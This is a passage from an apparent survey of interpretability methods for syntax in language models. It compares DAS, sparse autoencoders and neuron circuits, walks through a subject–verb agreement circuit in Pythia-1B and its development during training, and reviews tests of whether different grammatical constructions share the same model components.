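Success on new sentences is not enough to show that a model uses a direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that returns its input x unchanged. It has three hidden units:

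h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units, adds 2 to each of them. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is what the source input would produce, although h₃ hasn't changed. As with "dog" and "give", one part of the direction captures the difference between the inputs and another part affects the output.

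MLP blocks have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, a block has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 units, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the neurons of the layer 8 MLP block, which earlier work on the John-and-Mary sentences had found to contribute little, and on the residual stream just after it. They tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates.

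| What they swapped | Share of the gap between the names removed | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

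Swapping one direction in the MLP block removes nearly half of the gap, but swapping all the block's neurons at once, which includes that direction, makes the gap slightly larger. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when Makelov and colleagues remove the part of it that cannot influence the output. They call this an "interpretability illusion". They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. The residual-stream direction passes the same checks, so they don't reject DAS itself.

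Wu and colleagues, who include several developers of DAS, got almost the same results for both locations but reject the word "illusion". They object, among other things, to measuring a patch by how much of the gap it removes, because a patch can remove half the gap without changing the model's prediction. For example, about 50% of the gap is gone if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. They instead take the switch rate of about 4% to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP block. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to a prediction, so one that removes half the gap matters even if it switches nothing. Wu and colleagues' own results support this argument, since each individual head in layer 8 had a switch rate of zero, including the two that both groups regard as important.

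They also argue that the check for ignored parts would reject genuine directions. In the tiny network, the direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, but the swap formula assumes a vector of length 1. Rescaled to that length, the part becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5 and the swap raises the output to 5, so the genuine direction passes. The "illusory" direction also passes, because removing its ignored part leaves the same vector. A network with a single output is therefore too simple to show whether the check works.

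Wu and colleagues' broader argument is stronger. Activations normally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine feature will often have an ignored component too, and finding one doesn't prove that the feature is an illusion. They also object to a further experiment on factual knowledge, in which Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, because such a direction only has to return a memorised answer.

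The two groups disagree more about terminology than about what happens in GPT-2. The whole-block swap is the most useful evidence for locating grammar because it suggests that this MLP block contributes little in normal use. Two contributions that cancel out would give the same result, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely. They recommend making swaps in the residual stream, where nothing computed earlier at that position can bypass them. CausalGym's directions are all in the residual stream, yet DAS still had large effects on "dog" and "give" there, so choosing this location reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

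### Sparse autoencoders and agreement

To use DAS or a probe, researchers need to know which feature they are looking for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require this. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + c + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. The vector c is constant, and the error ε is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Training minimises the size of ε plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f's. The penalty pushes most of the f's to zero. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M with 64 times as many features as the activation has units. On average, 3 to 215 features were active at once, and the error made up 1% to 17% of the variance, depending on the component.

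They then looked for agreement circuits in four of the structures that Finlayson and colleagues had used, such as "The athlete that the managers like", which continues with "does". They treated every feature and every error, at each word position, as a separate node. For each node they estimated the effect of swapping in its value from the sentence with the other subject number, using gradients averaged over ten points between the two values, and kept the nodes with the largest estimates. To test the resulting circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculated

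faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with no nodes) / (gap with the full model − gap with no nodes)

A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's whole preference. A circuit of fewer than 100 feature nodes reproduced most of the preference, while a circuit of what Marks and colleagues call neurons needed about 1,500 to reproduce half of it. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the preference, but hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect.

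These figures make SAEs look somewhat better than they are. The circuits also depend on error nodes, each of which is an entire vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors, the model's performance fell sharply. They also left the first two of the model's six layers intact, because components there tend to respond to particular words that may not occur in the test sentences.

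To see what the features do, they examined a smaller circuit for agreement across a relative clause. Some of its features respond to the number of the subject, and others to the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. Attention carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, where other features raise the probability of singular or plural verbs. This is a plausible account of agreement, but the circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so about four fifths of the preference depends on parts of the model outside the circuit.

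People rated features from the agreement circuit as easier to interpret than neurons, with average scores of 62.3 and 30.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings have a serious weakness for work on syntax, though. Marks and colleagues noticed that the raters, who were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, often described a feature by topic and overlooked its grammatical role, such as marking plural nouns.

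### Neuron circuits can be just as small

Marks and colleagues call any unit of an activation vector a neuron, including the units of an MLP block's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this definition made neurons look worse than they are. Inside an MLP block, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. The block then mixes the neurons into its output, where no such function applies. Features there could lie along any set of directions, so the choice to measure single output units is arbitrary.

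The researchers repeated the agreement experiment in Llama 3.1 8B with the same four structures, using 300 pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output units, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The remaining difference came from the ranking method. When the researchers replaced averaged gradients with relevance patching, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the preference. This made the neuron circuits about as small as the SAE circuits. Results from two Gemma models gave further support, and neurons still did well when ranked without paired sentences.

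Arora, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even a small circuit, if reasonably complete, has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. To reach 80% faithfulness with the MLP neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections. However, the low ratings people gave neurons in Marks and colleagues' study may not apply to these circuits, because those neurons included units of attention outputs and the residual stream.

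### Different features from the same data

MLP neurons are part of the model, so everyone who studies the same model finds the same ones, but SAE features depend on a second round of training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They found similar variation in three language models and several types of SAE. SAEs with the kind of sparsity penalty that Marks and colleagues used were more consistent than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active.

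This instability is less damaging if the important features recur across training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict words. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms. But groups of them often cover the same small region of activation space in every run, although each SAE divides that region differently.

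A grammatical feature that needs several dimensions could therefore appear as different sets of features in different SAEs, even if the model hasn't changed. This is another reason not to conclude too much from Hardy and Padó's failure to find features specific to grammatical errors. For agreement, this would be easy to test by retraining the SAEs from a different initialization and checking how much of the circuit reappears.

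### Choosing a method

Patching whole components is the best way to start looking for the layer or head that matters, because it involves no training and so cannot overfit. A linear probe or a difference in means is an easy way to test whether a single direction carries the feature, and these methods had more selective effects than DAS in the largest Pythia models.

DAS is worth using when those directions have little effect but patching the whole activation has a large one, which suggests that the feature is present but the simpler methods have missed it. It can also test whether a direction learned from one construction works in another. In either case, researchers should train it on varied sentences, test it on new words and templates, and run the control with arbitrary labels. If a direction has a much larger effect than the component that contains it, they should suspect the kind of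 artefact Makelov and colleagues describe.

SAEs are most useful when researchers don't know in advance what a model might represent. For example, few people would have thought to look for a feature that marks the start of both relative clauses and prepositional phrases. MLP neurons are better for following a circuit through training because they are available at every checkpoint, while an SAE trained on one checkpoint may not fit the next.

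## A worked case: subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B

Yao and colleagues combined several of these methods to study English agreement. They built a small circuit for the fully trained Pythia-1B and tracked agreement across saved checkpoints of that model and of ten Pythia-410M runs with different random seeds. Pythia-1B has 16 layers with eight attention heads each, both numbered from 0, so L13 H7 is head 7 in layer 13.

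### Building the circuit

Yao and colleagues ran the search on the 400 training pairs of the type "The guard/guards near the doctors". They patched and ablated each of the 128 attention heads at the last word and scored each head by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. L13 H7 scored 67.1%, followed by L15 H2 at 14.2% and L7 H6 at 6.4%.

They scored neurons with relevance patching, where a high positive score suggests that the neuron supports the right verb. They then added a few neurons by hand from an earlier analysis with DAS. That analysis had found one direction for grammatical number at each layer, but the direction changed between layers, apparently because the MLP blocks kept adding information about number. To find the neurons responsible, they took the vector that each neuron adds to a plural sentence but not to a singular one, and checked how closely it aligned with the next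 layer's number direction.

This gave them 21 candidates. They removed each candidate in turn, measured how much the circuit's necessity and sufficiency changed on the training pairs, and dropped the one whose removal had the least effect. After three rounds, 18 neurons remained.

Yao and colleagues had no fixed rule for how many neurons to take from the ranking, which ones to add by hand, or when to stop pruning. They acknowledge this and don't claim that the circuit is the smallest or best possible. Another team following the same steps could well get a somewhat different list, though it would probably overlap a good deal with this one, because all 18 neurons are among the top 35 in three versions of the gradient ranking.

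### What each part does

| Position | Components | Active when | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 10 neurons in layers 1–12 | The noun is plural | Mark the noun as plural |
| Last word | Head L13 H7 | | Brings the subject's number to this position |
| Last word | 1 neuron in layer 14 | The subject is plural | Favours "are", "were" and "have" |
| Last word | 2 neurons in layer 14 | The subject is singular | Favour "is", "was" and "has" |
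| Last word | 4 neurons in layers 14–15 | The subject is plural | Work against the plural verb |
| Last word | 1 neuron in layer 15 | The subject is singular | Works against the singular verb |

To find out what the subject neurons respond to, the researchers gave the model "The" followed by a single word, using 447 nouns in both singular and plural and 144 words that aren't nouns. The ten neurons' average activations were between 1.0 and 3.6 on plural nouns and about −0.1 on singular ones. The activation function in these neurons can't go below about −0.17, so −0.1 means a neuron is practically off. Most of the other words had the same effect as singular nouns. At the subject, this circuit therefore has a signal for "plural" but no separate signal for "singular".

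The words in this test weren't the subject of anything, so the neurons seem to detect plural nouns in general, and "doctors" would presumably activate them too. Something else has to ensure that the verb agrees with "guard". The obvious candidate is the attention pattern of L13 H7, which sets how much the head takes from each word, but Yao and colleagues don't analyse what produces that pattern. Their circuit shows how number gets from the subject to the verb, but not how the model works out which noun is the subject, which is arguably the more syntactic half of the task.

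The neurons at the last word respond to information about the subject's grammatical number that reaches that position. One neuron in layer 14 has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones, and its output favours plural verbs. Another averages −0.05 after plural subjects and 1.67 after singular ones, and favours singular verbs. The five neurons that work against agreement respond to number in the same way, but their output favours the wrong verb form. Ablating any one of them increases the agreement gap by 2.7% to 7.0%. They may keep the model from becoming overconfident, but the study doesn't test this.

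### How much of the preference the circuit accounts for

On the 192 evaluation pairs, the agreement gap is normally 3.48, or about 32 to 1 in favour of the right verb. With the circuit's activations set to their averages, the gap falls to 0.76, or about 2 to 1. With activations copied from the sentence with the other subject number, it moves to −2.29, and the model now favours the wrong verb by about 10 to 1. A complete reversal would give −3.48. Therefore

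necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 2.72 / 3.48 = 78%
sufficiency = [3.48 − (−2.29)] / [3.48 − (−3.48)] = 5.77 / 6.96 = 83%

The table compares the circuit with larger and smaller parts of the model. The "scope" is everything the researchers could have used to build this route: all neurons in layers 1–12 at the subject, head L13 H7, and all neurons in layers 14–15 at the last word.

| Part of the model | Gap when averaged | Necessity | Gap when swapped | Sufficiency |
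|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scope | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |
| Circuit (18 neurons and L13 H7) | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| L13 H7 alone | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| One direction in L13 H7 | 1.01 | 71% | −1.50 | 71% |
| The other 255 dimensions of L13 H7 | 3.64 | −5% | 3.71 | −3% |

The circuit has about 94% of the scope's effect with 18 of the scope's 114,688 neurons. This overstates the neurons' contribution, because the circuit and the scope both contain L13 H7, which has most of the effect by itself. The 18 neurons add 11 percentage points of necessity and 15 of sufficiency.

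These figures also can't show that the subject neurons feed L13 H7, because patching the whole circuit overwrites that head's output. Anything the subject neurons contribute to the 83% must therefore reach the verb through other heads. The evidence for the link comes from Yao and colleagues' tests of blocking individual heads, which found that most of the top-ranked neurons in the final model depended mainly on L13 H7.

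As another check, they left the circuit unchanged and replaced the activations of all other neurons in the scope with those from randomly chosen sentences. The gap was 3.68 when the random sentence's subject had the same number as the original and 3.54 when it had the opposite number. The other neurons therefore have little influence on the choice of verb as long as the circuit is intact.

The single direction comes from DAS, which gave nearly identical results from three random starting points. Its effect is 71.5%, slightly larger than the whole head's 68%, and the other 255 dimensions have a small effect in the opposite direction (−3.3%). An effect larger than the whole head's can be a sign of an artefact, but here the two parts add up to almost exactly the head's effect. These results cover only the main template, so they don't show whether the same direction carries number in other structures.

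### New sentences, and the failure with adverbs

| Test | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main template | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No distractor | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |
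| New subjects | The lawyer near the doctors | | 82% |
| New verbs | runs/run instead of is/are | | 85% |
| Place phrase first | At the office, the guard near the doctors | | 85% |
| Longer distractor | The guard near the respected senior doctors | | 88% |
| Adverb added | The guard near the doctors often | | 42% |

The researchers chose the circuit using only the main template, so these results are strong evidence that it isn't specific to that template's words or word positions. The result for place phrases also shows that the circuit doesn't just carry the number of the first noun. The relative clauses are a weaker test than they might seem, because their distractors are always singular.

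Yao and colleagues also copied the circuit's activations from one structure into another. In the main template, activations from subject relatives had a sufficiency of 97% and those from object relatives 95%, but activations from sentences like "The guards" reached only 59%. In those sentences the model doesn't have to move number information to another word, so the activations may be less suitable for a sentence in which it does.

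With an added adverb, the swap reduces the gap only from 3.70 to 0.56, so on average the model still scores the original verb higher. The circuit works with longer distractors, so distance can't be the reason. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last word may work only directly after a noun phrase. "Noun phrase" must mean the whole subject here, because the circuit works after "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb. They propose keeping the earlier parts of the circuit fixed and searching for the neurons that select the verb after an adverb.

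### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit includes only one of the model's routes for number. L15 H2 carries a weaker signal from the subject to the last word, and some information also passes through the preposition. In the final model, the information L13 H7 takes from "near" has about half as much effect as the information it takes from the subject, but the circuit contains no neurons at the preposition.

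It also leaves out the MLP block in layer 0 at the subject. Setting this block's output to its average raises the surprisal of the right verb by 0.82 nats, which typically cuts the verb's probability by more than half. Doing the same in layer 5 has almost no effect. Yao and colleagues suggest that layer 0 may build the number feature that the rest of the circuit passes on. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because averaging the block's output probably destroys other information about the noun as well, and the test measured only the probability of the right verb, not how it compared with that of the wrong verb.

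### How the circuit changes during training

Pythia-1B learns agreement early in training. At step 2,000 of 143,000 (1.4% of training), it got 99.0% of the pairs right, compared with 94.8% at the end. The median accuracy of the Pythia-410M runs was 96.9% at step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end. The agreement gap grew slightly in both cases, so the typical preference didn't weaken even though accuracy fell.

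*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found the same timing with other test items, the agreement items from BLiMP. Pythia-1B's accuracy on these rose from near chance at 128 million training tokens to above 90% at 4 billion (about 2,000 steps), then remained stable up to 286 billion. A smaller change around 1 billion tokens suggests that the model learned some easier cases, such as irregular plural subjects, before it could handle distractors inside clauses.

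Yao and colleagues measured the circuit's size at each checkpoint by ranking all the neurons at the subject and counting how many of the top ones they needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. The table gives this count for Pythia-1B, along with the scores of its three main heads.

| Step | Subject neurons needed | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | at most 3.5% |
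| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Between steps 2,000 and 18,000, the number of neurons in the set falls by a factor of 26 while the model remains good at agreement. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already there at step 8,000, and 18 of them are still there at the end of training. The neurons stay much the same, but the head that carries their information changes. Early on, most of the top-ranked neurons act through L15 H7. Later, many act partly through L15 H7 and partly through L13 H7, and by the end most act mainly through L13 H7.

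The runs of Pythia-410M show the same shrinkage. The median number of subject neurons needed falls from about 470 at step 2,000 to about 20 at the end. The number doesn't fall steadily in every run, and in seeds 2 and 9 it rises again late in training, to 48 and 58. The leading head changes in six of the ten runs, and the set of three highest-scoring heads differs between step 2,000 and the end in all ten.

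In Pythia-1B, the leading head moves from layer 15 to layer 13, which leaves two later layers to process the number after it arrives. The smaller models don't support this as an explanation for the change. Their new leading head is in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one. Pythia-1B is also unusual in relying more and more on a single head. In eight of the ten smaller models, the leading head at the end of training scores lower than the one at step 2,000, so a circuit with only one head might describe many of those models less well.

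Two of the runs had loss spikes, sudden setbacks in training that hurt their performance on other benchmarks. In seed 3, the number of subject neurons needed jumped around step 83,000 and then fell again. None of the 12 neurons in the set at step 50,000 was in the final set of 30, but agreement accuracy didn't suffer as the model replaced them. Seed 4 had its spike around step 123,000, lost much of its ability to handle agreement and relearned it, but still needed 255 neurons at the end of training.

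The size estimates are rough, because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. The estimates would also be too high for early circuits if the gradient method ranked neurons less accurately at early checkpoints. A second version of the ranking, which lets gradients pass through other MLP blocks, gives the same trend, but it could have the same problem. At a stricter threshold of 70%, the count for Pythia-1B rises again at the final checkpoint, possibly because the model depends more on neurons at the last word by then. The decline from 555 neurons to a few dozen is probably too large to be an artefact of these choices, but the later changes, between 21 and 41 neurons, may not be meaningful.

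Yao and colleagues speculate that the first circuit forms from whatever features happen to be useful, and that a smaller, more specialised one then develops out of it. They compare this with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later switches to a simpler general solution. Testing the early circuits on relative clauses and new words would show whether they are less general than the later one, but the researchers report those tests only for the final model.

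### Does the algorithm stay the same?

A model could change which heads and neurons it uses and still solve the task by the same steps. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found this in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the John-and-Mary task they studied, some heads detect the repeated name, others direct attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name. At many checkpoints, they measured how much of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected type. The scores stayed fairly level, mostly above 50% and above 70% for the last step, even as individual heads changed roles. In the smallest model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion.

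Tigges and colleagues also studied agreement, but they measured only the model's performance, the circuit's size and how much its components overlapped between checkpoints. They didn't work out the algorithm for agreement, so their evidence for a stable algorithm doesn't extend to it. They found no consistent trend in circuit size, which is compatible with the later finding that agreement circuits shrink, because they counted whole heads and MLP blocks. A block counts as one component whether the model relies on 500 of its neurons or on five, so their circuits could stay the same size while the number of important neurons fell sharply.

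The results suggest that Pythia-1B's basic mechanism for agreement stays the same from step 2,000 on, while its details change. Neurons at the subject encode whether it is singular or plural, and an attention head moves that information to the last word. But at step 2,000, the highest gradient score of any neuron at the last word is a fifth of the highest at the subject, and by the end of training it is 1.7 times as high. At the preposition, the highest score grows from 3% to 59% of the subject's. The model seems to add intermediate steps as training continues, as Arora and colleagues saw with filler–gap dependencies and NPIs.

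Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, looked at syntax more broadly. Their Syntactic Sensitivity Index uses BLiMP pairs to measure how consistently a model's activations distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The index grows during training and becomes concentrated in certain layers. Models trained from different seeds have similar profiles across layers, but their most sensitive neurons overlap by only about 1.5%. Neurons with the same number in different runs have no special relation, so the low overlap doesn't mean that the models work differently. Duan and colleagues write that the seeds converge after 16 million tokens, but the statistic they report shows more divergence later. Like a probe, the index measures differences in activations without showing whether the model uses them.

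Other work has found similar changes outside syntax. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a circuit for another task shrinks from 24 components at step 1,000 to 13 at step 143,000. Two heads that help early in training later work against the right answer, so removing either one improves performance. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) takes the term "representational drift" from neuroscience, where the neurons that carry a representation can change over days or weeks while an animal's behaviour stays the same. It cautions that earlier studies of language models compared checkpoints far apart and did not measure how much change to expect from noise alone.

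As a counterexample, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) followed five induction heads in a model with 124 million parameters. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. All five kept their roles through the 8,000 further steps studied after training switched from one collection of web text to another. The two collections were similar, though, and a longer run or a switch to code or other languages might have changed the heads' roles.

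## Testing whether different constructions use the same components

Pythia-1B can make a verb agree with its subject, link "what" to a gap and predict "any" in the right contexts. Researchers have used three tests to find out whether a model uses the same components for tasks like these. The first selects the most important components for each construction separately and counts how many appear in both selections. The second patches every component for each construction and compares the resulting maps, which also accounts for the size of each effect. Neither test shows that a component passes on the same information in both cases. An attention head might carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural in one sentence and about the presence of a "what" in another, and it would still appear in both selections and both maps. The third, a transfer test, addresses this by learning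 an intervention on one construction and applying it to another.

### Selecting units for 67 kinds of sentence pair

Kryvosheieva and colleagues counted overlaps for all 67 BLiMP paradigms in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They adapted a method from neuroscience, where researchers find the brain regions that process faces by comparing activity while people look at faces and at other objects. Here the comparison is between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each paradigm, the researchers went through four steps:

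1. Run the model on the sentences and record every residual-stream unit in every layer at the last token.
2. Take the absolute values, so that only the strength of a unit's activation counts and not its sign.
3. Compare each unit's values on the two kinds of sentence with a Welch t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by its standard error.
4. Keep the 1% of units with the highest t-values.

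In GPT-2 XL, this selects 768 of the 76,800 units. The last token of a BLiMP sentence is normally the full stop, so the activations used to select the units come from after the error. The selected units therefore may not be the ones that determine whether the model predicts "disgust" or "disgusts".

To test whether the selection was stable, the researchers split each paradigm's 1,000 pairs in half and selected units from each half. The two selections shared between 62.99% and 95.45% of their units, depending on the paradigm. As a control, they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap was 1.03%, so the method doesn't simply select units with unusually large activations.

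This control doesn't show that the units respond to grammar, because random labels remove every consistent difference between the two groups of sentences. In the BLiMP pair "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "\*The truck has ever tipped over", a unit that just responded to the word "ever" could be found in both halves.

Next, they selected units on one half of the pairs, set them to zero, and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for the same number of random units. The models differed a great deal:

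| Model | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.54 |
| Falcon3-3B | 5.28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.92 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.76 |

Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is only 3.9 points. The advantage over random units also depends on how many units the researchers ablate and what they replace them with:

| Ablation | Selected units | Random units |
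|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% of units, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% of units, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% of units, set to an average | 7.88 | 5.82 |

The "average" in the last row is a single number for the whole model, not each unit's own average. In five of the seven models it is almost zero, so for those models this intervention is practically the same as the previous one and is a weak independent check.

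In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) criticise an earlier study that selected units in a similar way. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and setting them to zero can damage a model regardless of what they do. The control with random labels shows that such units don't dominate the selection in general, but a few of them could still account for much of the damage. Ablating the units for one paradigm and testing the model on another would help to rule this out and would also test sharing causally, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues report only ablations within a paradigm. Kumon and Yanaka object that the study doesn't verify the units' effect on behaviour. This overlooks the ablations, but it is a fair criticism of the claims about sharing, which rest on overlap alone.

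### What counts as a large overlap

If two random selections each contain a fraction p of a model's N units, they share p²N units on average. In GPT-2 XL, where each selection contains 1% of the units, that is 0.01² × 76,800, or about 8 units, which is 0.01% of the model but 1% of each selection. Kryvosheieva and colleagues give the chance level as 0.01% of all units but report their overlaps as a percentage of the selection. The chance level for these overlaps is therefore about 1%, which agrees with the 1.03% from the random labels. An overlap of 63% is about 63 times the chance level, rather than the 6,300 times that the 0.01% figure would imply.

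Even a 1% baseline can be too low, because it assumes that every unit is equally likely to be selected. When the researchers searched the outputs of attention and MLP blocks instead of the residual stream, most of the units for subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement were in the final layers, and most of the units for islands and NPIs were in the first layers. If two selections, each containing 1% of a model's units, both fall within the same tenth of the model, they would share 10% of their units by chance. Selections from different layers would share less than 1%, which may be why one agreement paradigm and one island paradigm have an overlap of only 0.05%.

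The table shows the average overlaps that involve agreement, across the seven models:

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two determiner–noun agreement paradigms | 68.91% |
| Two subject–verb agreement paradigms | 40.29% |
| Two anaphor agreement paradigms | 23.10% |
| Paradigms from different types of agreement | 15.26–23.17% |
| Agreement and replaced words | 13.33% |
| Agreement and other phenomena | 5.72–8.23% |
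| Random selections | 1% |

The two highest overlap figures are too large to be explained by similar position in the network alone. Even if both selections came entirely from the same layer of a 28-layer model, they would share only 28% by chance. The overlap between different types of agreement is harder to interpret because both the layers and the sentences are similar.

The 13.33% comes from another control, in which Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, and checked by hand that the result was still grammatical. They selected the units that best distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones. These units overlap with the agreement units slightly less than the units for different types of agreement overlap with each other. The researchers take this as evidence that the agreement units are mainly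 syntactic.

However, the margin is small, only 2 points at the low end, and the agreement units overlap more with the units for replaced words than with those for NPIs, islands and other grammatical phenomena. This may be because an agreement error and a replaced word both change a single noun, verb or determiner. Some of the units that the types of agreement share may therefore respond to an unexpected word or word form.

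BLiMP's other categories are less coherent. Paradigms about quantifiers or irregular forms share few units with others in their category, even though each paradigm has a stable set of units. Over all 12 categories, overlap is higher within a category than across categories (t = 2.07, p = 0.0312), but this p-value must come from a one-sided test, since a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that models don't have generic syntax units, noting that no unit was selected for all 67 paradigms. This is a very strict criterion. One unit in Gemma was selected for 52 paradigms, whereas a randomly chosen unit would be selected for fewer than one on average. That unit may be an outlier or may respond to errors in general, but it isn't specific to one construction.

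### Russian, Chinese and 57 languages

The same pattern appears in Russian and Chinese, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested only in Gemma. Split-half overlap averages 65.97% in Russian and 81.60% in Chinese, compared with 82.52% for English in the same model. Agreement within noun phrases and anaphor agreement are among the three most distinct categories in Russian, and anaphor number agreement is the most distinct in Chinese. Some other kinds of agreement in these languages aren't especially distinct.

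On average, the units for agreement overlap by 9.99% between Russian and English and by 2.22% between Chinese and English. Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, so the Chinese items test other things, such as whether a noun has the right classifier (a word that links the noun to a number).

For subject–verb agreement, the researchers also compared 90 languages from MultiBLiMP. The overlap ranges from zero, for Tamil and Breton among others, to 71.84% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. In the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, overlap tends to be higher between languages with more similar syntax. These languages also tend to be related and to have similar words, and the analysis doesn't separate those factors from syntax.

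### Three attention heads for seven filler–gap constructions

Kumon and Yanaka compared patching maps of seven filler–gap constructions in Pythia-1B, including embedded questions, relative clauses, clefts and topicalizations. In all seven, the same three attention heads (L7 H5, L7 H6 and L9 H2) stand out at the last word. Early MLP blocks process the filler, these heads carry the information to the verb, and later MLP blocks turn it into a prediction. The capital-city control gives a different map, so distance alone doesn't explain the result.

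In larger Pythia models and two Gemma models, the seven constructions also share heads, in relatively earlier layers. Common constructions come to share components sooner in training. By step 4,000, Pythia-1B's residual-stream effects for embedded questions were close to their final level, while those for pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is") were still below theirs at step 10,000. The treebank that Boguraev and colleagues used to estimate frequencies contains 308 embedded questions and 6 pseudo-clefts.

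NPIs don't show the same unity. Kumon and Yanaka tested "any" and "ever" in eight contexts, such as after "no", "if", "only" and "the fastest". With "no", the information moves to the last word in earlier layers than it does in other contexts. With "if" and with superlatives, different attention and MLP blocks have the largest effects. A 2021 probing study by Jaap Jumelet and colleagues suggested that an LSTM handles NPIs through one general property, whether a context allows inferences from a general term to a more specific one, as "No dogs barked" implies "No poodles barked". Kumon and Yanaka find no sign of a single mechanism like this in Pythia.

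They compare the maps by eye, without a statistic, and describe the difference between NPIs and filler–gap dependencies as slight. The NPI items also vary more. In most of the filler–gap constructions the filler is a word like "who", while the NPI contexts depend on determiners, conjunctions, adjectives and the position of a verb. The model has to recognise these in different ways before it can use them, so the maps could differ in the early layers even if a later stage were the same. But clefts and topicalizations have noun phrases as fillers and still rely on the same three heads, so varied wording doesn't necessarily lead to different maps.

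### What happens when the heads are amplified

To test whether the three heads matter beyond the templates used to find them, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' activations in Pythia-1B by a factor between 0.8 and 1.5 and ran the model on BLiMP. With factors above 1, accuracy on each filler–gap paradigm improved or stayed the same. Accuracy usually rose steadily with the factor, although on one paradigm it was higher at 0.8 than with the heads unchanged. The paradigms that improved include some with a gap in subject position or after a preposition, whereas the templates have only object gaps.

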